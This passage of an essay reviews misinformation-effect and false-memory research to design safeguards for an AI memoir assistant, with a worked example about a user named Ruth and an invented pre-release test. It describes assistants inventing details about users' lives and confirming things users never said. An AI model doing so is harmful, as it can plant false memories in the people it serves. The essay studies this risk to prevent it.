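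Wulff and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment in which a warning given straight after the false details still worked when people were tested 48 hours later. These results suggest that a warning should appear beside the draft, not a month later when Ruth starts to talk about the car. She might need the warning again, because she will reread the chapter. Loftus and colleagues cite one study in which an immediate warning worked for false details that people had encountered once but not for repeated ones, though a later study found that warnings could help with both.

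The assistant could also warn her before she reads the draft. Karanian, Thomas and Race (2024) found that such a warning changes how people store what they then hear (*Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*). According to Loftus and colleagues, however, the protection tends to wear off after a long delay.

Families often returned to the same place every year, so Ruth may have mixed up several summers at the lake. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* found that warnings also reduced people's acceptance of false details about one of a series of similar events, at least when they had to recognise the right answer.

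Warnings can make people doubt things that are true. In Wulff and colleagues' first experiment, among people who had recalled the film, those who received no warning correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about details the recap had got right, compared with 68 per cent for those who were warned. A memoir full of warnings might lead Ruth to doubt the tin roof. This is another reason to attach warnings to particular details.

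### When the false detail seems to be one's own

Warnings work less well when people don't know which source to distrust. In the two experiments in *Retrieval-Enhanced Suggestibility*, researchers told people before the final test that their earlier answers had been inconsistent. Those who had recalled the event before being given the false details were still more suggestible than those who hadn't. A person who learns only that her answers differ knows that one is wrong, but not which one or why. If an assistant told Ruth that she had described the lake differently in March, she might well keep the newer version.

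*Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* describes a similar difficulty. Witnesses had to explain to a judge their identification of a suspect, which the researchers had secretly changed. Warning witnesses that procedural errors can occur did not make them more likely to notice the change, but warned witnesses who noticed it did so sooner.

Researchers have had more success reversing false memories that seemed to come from someone else. In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021) enlisted parents to help them try to implant memories of two plausible childhood events, such as getting lost or running away, in students. After three interviews, 27 per cent of the students had false memories when the interviewers used little suggestion, and 56 per cent when they used a lot.

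The researchers then tried to undo the memories in two steps (University of Portsmouth, 2021). They first reminded the 52 participants that memories can come from photographs or family stories, and asked them for the source of each of their four memories. Later, a new interviewer explained that repeated requests to remember something can create false memories, and asked them to reconsider the events. The rates of false memory fell to about 15 and 25 per cent, the same as after the first interview, while memories of true events were much less affected. A year later, after the researchers had told everyone the truth, the rate was 5 per cent.

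This method is promising for assistants because it doesn't require anyone to know what really happened. An assistant could ask Ruth whether the picture of the car comes from the day itself, a photograph, something her brother said or an earlier draft. But many people stopped remembering the false event and still believed it had happened. According to *Unringing the bell*, about 60 per cent of the students who had faced heavy suggestion still accepted the event after both steps.

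A full explanation is better at correcting false beliefs, but only someone who knows that the event is false can give one. In the repeat of the shopping centre study, interviewers explained that they had invented the event, why they had done so and how memory can go wrong. Before the explanation, 52 per cent of participants believed in the event without remembering it. Immediately afterwards, 7 per cent believed in it. The share who said they remembered it fell more slowly, from 14 per cent to 11 per cent and then to 6 per cent three days later, and most of those who still remembered it no longer believed it. If a company learns that its assistant has invented details, it should tell the affected users which details were invented and explain how this happened.

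Asking people where a memory came from is less useful if the false suggestion seems to have come from them. In *Trained but still tricked*, Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025) suggested a false childhood event to 294 people, mostly students, by misleading them about their own earlier answers, a method called blind implantation. A day later, about half watched a video on how false memories arise and practised distinguishing what they had seen from what they had heard or imagined. The others learned about music and the brain and played Tetris. Afterwards, 25.5 per cent of the trained group and 25.2 per cent of the others remembered the false event or believed it had happened.

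Bücken and colleagues suggest that the exercises may have been too easy or too numerous, and that people may find a false report hard to identify when they think they made it themselves. More training might not help, but a copy of the participants' original answers would have exposed the false claim immediately. This is the best argument for keeping Ruth's first account, though no one has tested that safeguard directly.

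### Sponsors and campaigns

Companies could keep advertising and political persuasion out of conversations in which people recall their lives. They would also have to stop sponsors from choosing the questions and avoid using the answers to target people later. These measures would address the motive for influence and remove an opportunity for it, because people may pay close attention to anything they read about an event they have just described.

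No one seems to have tested this kind of separation. There is some evidence for a weaker measure, telling people who is behind a message. In a 1980 study that Blank and Launay describe, false details about a car accident had almost no effect when people knew the details came from the driver's lawyer. But those people knew the source when they took the test. Ruth may have forgotten the sponsor by the time it matters, so it would be safer to leave the sponsored question out.

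Free apps may depend on advertising, so some users would have to pay or lose the service. The rule also shouldn't stop people from talking about politics. Someone who spent a year on strike needs to be able to write about it, and the assistant can help as long as it doesn't try to win votes.

### How often to ask

Repeated prompts give people more chances to start remembering false details. *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’* describes an experiment in which Hyman and colleagues asked 51 students about invented childhood events, such as spilling a punch bowl at a wedding. None recalled the false event in the first interview, but 17.6 per cent did in the second and 25.4 per cent in the third. Recall of true events also rose, from 88.7 to 95.1 per cent. The interviewers kept suggesting the false event and pressing for details, so the result doesn't show that neutral questions would have the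 same effect.

Loftus and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which people encountered false details about a burglary either once or three times. Repetition made them more suggestible, especially if the details came in different forms, such as text and speech. A memoir assistant that writes a detail in a chapter and then mentions it on the phone also repeats it in both forms.

These studies support a strict limit on repeating anything the user didn't say, but they don't establish how many times an assistant may safely ask about an event. A sensible rule would be to ask once and return to the subject only if the user brings it up. This would also keep a support chatbot from repeatedly raising the same grievance. The drawback is that Ruth would miss some of the benefit of practicing recall, and she might enjoy talking about the lake again.

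### Children, older people and people in crisis

Wylie, Patihis and colleagues (2014), in *Misinformation Effect in Older versus Younger Adults*, pooled earlier studies and found that older adults were more susceptible to misleading details than younger ones, and that the difference was largest for the oldest. They recommend using the Cognitive Interview, asking people where a memory came from, and encouraging them to think carefully. Memoir services, which have many older customers, could build these methods into every conversation.

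Loftus and colleagues report that younger children are generally more suggestible. However, *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions* lists several kinds of experiment in which older children or adults made more errors. In one, 11- and 12-year-olds were more influenced than 6- and 7-year-olds by what others remembered. An assistant for children should therefore protect teenagers as well. It could refuse to write invented scenes about a child's real life and leave questions about possible abuse to trained interviewers.

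There is little direct evidence about people in crisis. Loftus and colleagues describe research in which severe stress during an event made memories of it less accurate, but stress afterwards sometimes made people less suggestible. The case for extra care depends more on the harm a mistake could do. If someone is in danger, an assistant should stop exploring the past and help them reach a person who can support them.

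Special treatment also has drawbacks. To provide it, a company must find out people's ages or guess their state of mind, and some older users would resent a more restricted product. Loftus and colleagues note that even people with exceptionally accurate memories of their own lives are as susceptible to false details as anyone else. It would be simpler to make the safest settings the default for everyone and reserve special rules for children and emergencies.

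### Counting what an assistant invents

Before release, a company can test how often its assistant adds details or agrees with false ones. The test needs invented users, because the testers must know everything each user has and hasn't said. The figures below are also invented.

Suppose testers write 100 life stories and play the part of each person in a conversation with the assistant. The assistant then drafts a chapter from each conversation, using the same settings and stored notes that customers would get. Reviewers compare the chapters with the transcripts and find that 180 of the 6,000 details they can check have no basis in anything the tester said. That is only 3 per cent of the details, but an average of 1.8 per chapter.

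The reviewers will have missed some invented details. To estimate how many, the company secretly adds 50 false details to copies of the chapters, and the reviewers catch 40, or 80 per cent. If the assistant's own inventions are equally hard to spot, the chapters contain about 180 ÷ 0.8 = 225 of them, or 2.25 per chapter. At that rate, a book written at one chapter a week for a year would contain about 117. If one in five concerned what a relative did or felt, like the sentence about the car, there would be about 23 of those.

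In a second conversation, each tester asks the assistant to confirm one thing the user never said and one thing the user did say. Without the second question, an assistant that refused to confirm anything would get a perfect score. Suppose the company then builds a stricter version that may write only what it can link to a passage in the transcript, and repeats the test.

| Measure | First version | Stricter version |
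|---|---|---|
| Invented details per chapter, after correction | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Invented details in a year of weekly chapters | 117 | 39 |
| False claims confirmed | 22 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| True claims confirmed | 95 of 100 | 81 of 100 |

With 100 questions, the true rate of false confirmation is probably between 15 and 31 per cent for the first version and between 3 and 12 per cent for the stricter one, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. But the stricter assistant also fails more often to confirm things that users did tell it, which would annoy customers. Even if it had confirmed none of the 100 false claims, the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent, which would affect many people in a popular app.

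Testers should also check whether the chapters keep the users' doubts and whether the assistant's questions are one-sided. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or how it stores notes. Only an experiment with people could measure how many invented details real users come to remember.

### Which measures to trust most

The best-supported safeguard is to leave out details that the user didn't supply. The experiments pooled in *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* in effect test this safeguard, because they compare people who received false details with people who did not. The table ranks the measures by the amount of evidence that they would protect memory. It includes holding each draft back for a day so that the memory can restabilise, which a company worried about reconsolidation might add.

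| Rank | Measure | Evidence | Useful if reconsolidation plays no part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave out unsupported details, and test for them before release | Strong, though mostly from films and slides | Yes |
| 2 | Warn about or correct a specific detail soon after it appears | Strong on average, with varied results | Yes |
| 3 | Ask open questions and discourage guessing | Strong for fuller recall, but no reliable protection from later false details | Yes |
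| 4 | Limit repetition of unsupported details | Moderate, with no known safe number of prompts | Yes |
| 5 | Ask where a memory came from | Mixed: one clear success and one clear failure with childhood events | Yes |
| 6 | Refuse to confirm what the assistant can't know | Indirect, mainly from identifications of suspects | Yes |
| 7 | Take extra care with some groups | Good evidence of greater risk for older adults, little on which protection works | Yes |
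| 8 | Keep the first account unaltered | Indirect | Yes |
| 9 | Mark details the assistant added | Indirect: people forget sources, but no one has shown that marks help | Yes |
| 10 | Keep out advertising and political persuasion | Indirect | Yes |
| 11 | Hold each draft back for a day | Weak | Perhaps slightly, if people then read it less closely |

However, companies shouldn't adopt the measures in this order. Keeping the first account ranks low because no one has tested it, but several other measures depend on it. Without a record of what Ruth said, the assistant can't tell which details are unsupported, warn her about the right sentence or answer honestly when she asks whether she ever mentioned the car.
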